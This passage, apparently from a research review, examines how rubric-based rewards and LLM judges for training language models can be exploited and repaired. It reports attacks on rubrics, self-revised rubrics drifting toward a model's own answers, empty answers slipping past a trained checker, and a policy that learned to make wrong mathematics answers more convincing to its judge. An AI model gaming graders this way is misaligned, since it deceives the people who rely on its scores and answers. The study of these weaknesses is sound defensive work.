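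Agreement between judges did not show whether rubrics were safe from attack either. One existing set of rubrics had higher agreement, 0.558, but attacks on it succeeded 51.7% of the time. Judges can agree because they all read a flawed criterion in the same way. Roy, Pujari and colleagues did not use any of these rubrics as a training reward, and their attacker tested one criterion at a time, whereas a policy in training has to score well on the whole rubric.

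### When a model repairs its own rubrics

A model that revises its own rubrics could gradually fit them to its own answers. Dai and colleagues' procedure has this risk because the same model writes the honest answer and proposes the criteria that favor it. If the model is wrong about a drug dose, the revised rubric could require the wrong dose.

Dai and colleagues noticed that a rubric can look harder to exploit simply because it has become more lenient toward honest answers. Their system keeps a short set of rules for the model that writes rubrics. It penalizes a new version of the rules if honest answers score more than 0.02 above their original level, and it returns to an earlier version if the new one does worse. The final rules are to avoid verbs such as "mentions" and "discusses" and to require specific claims that a judge can check.

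In one experiment, an unmodified copy of the 9-billion-parameter model wrote the tasks, attacked and repaired the rubrics, and judged the answers. By its grading, the full system raised the HealthBench Professional score from 41.8 to 52.1. GPT-5.4 gave the same answers lower scores but found a larger gain, from 35.2 to 47.5. If the repairs had mainly taught the policy to score well with the original model, GPT-5.4 would probably have found a smaller gain. But this doesn't rule out drift. The same model wrote the baseline's rubrics, and both judges used the physicians' rubrics for the test, so neither measured how the generated rubrics changed.

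### Reducing reference anchoring

The right remedy for reference anchoring depends on why a correct answer fails to match the reference. The audit by Huang and colleagues showed that if the answer differs only in notation or wording, a checker trained on equivalent answers can accept it after matching rules have rejected it.

Applying the rules first does not limit the risk of exploitation. An empty answer fails the rules and goes to the trained checker, so a policy only has to fool that checker. Requiring a recognizable final answer before the second check would block some empty answers, but not a wrong number followed by misleading text.

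If the reference omits a correct answer, the grader needs more information. People can add missing answers to the reference list, as Kamalloo and colleagues did, but each mistaken addition creates a new false positive. Feng and colleagues also reduced false negatives by retrieving facts for their grader, but its overall advantage disappeared with a newer judge.

Telling a judge to accept any valid method takes less work than either, but the judge must be able to recognize a valid method. The physics judges had such an instruction and still withheld many marks from correct answers when they were given a false reference solution. That is a severe test, since the reference conflicted with the correct answers in its final numbers as well as its methods. It doesn't show how much the instruction helps when the reference is correct and the student solves the problem another way.

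### Adding a holistic judgment

A holistic score could penalize errors and padding that a rubric ignores, but none of the rubric remedies above adds one to the reward. Dai and colleagues come closest. They use rubric-free comparisons to decide which rubrics need repair during training, but the policy's reward still comes from the repaired rubric. Gunjal and colleagues also kept the rubric, although they asked a judge to read all of it and give a single score.

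The medical results of Mahmoud and colleagues give a rough idea of how much weight a separate holistic score might need. Judging by the criteria that the answers met, training against the strong verifier raised the rubric score by about 0.13. The overall rating from judges without the rubric fell by 1.02 on a scale from 1 to 7, or 0.17 of the range. If both scores were on a scale from 0 to 1, the trained and untrained models' answers would have scored equally with about 44% of the total weight on the holistic score.

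That calculation uses answers from a policy trained on rubric scores alone. A policy trained on the combined score would write different answers, perhaps with less padding, so a smaller weight might be enough. That policy might also learn to exploit the holistic judge, as the Gemma policy did when it made wrong mathematics answers more convincing.
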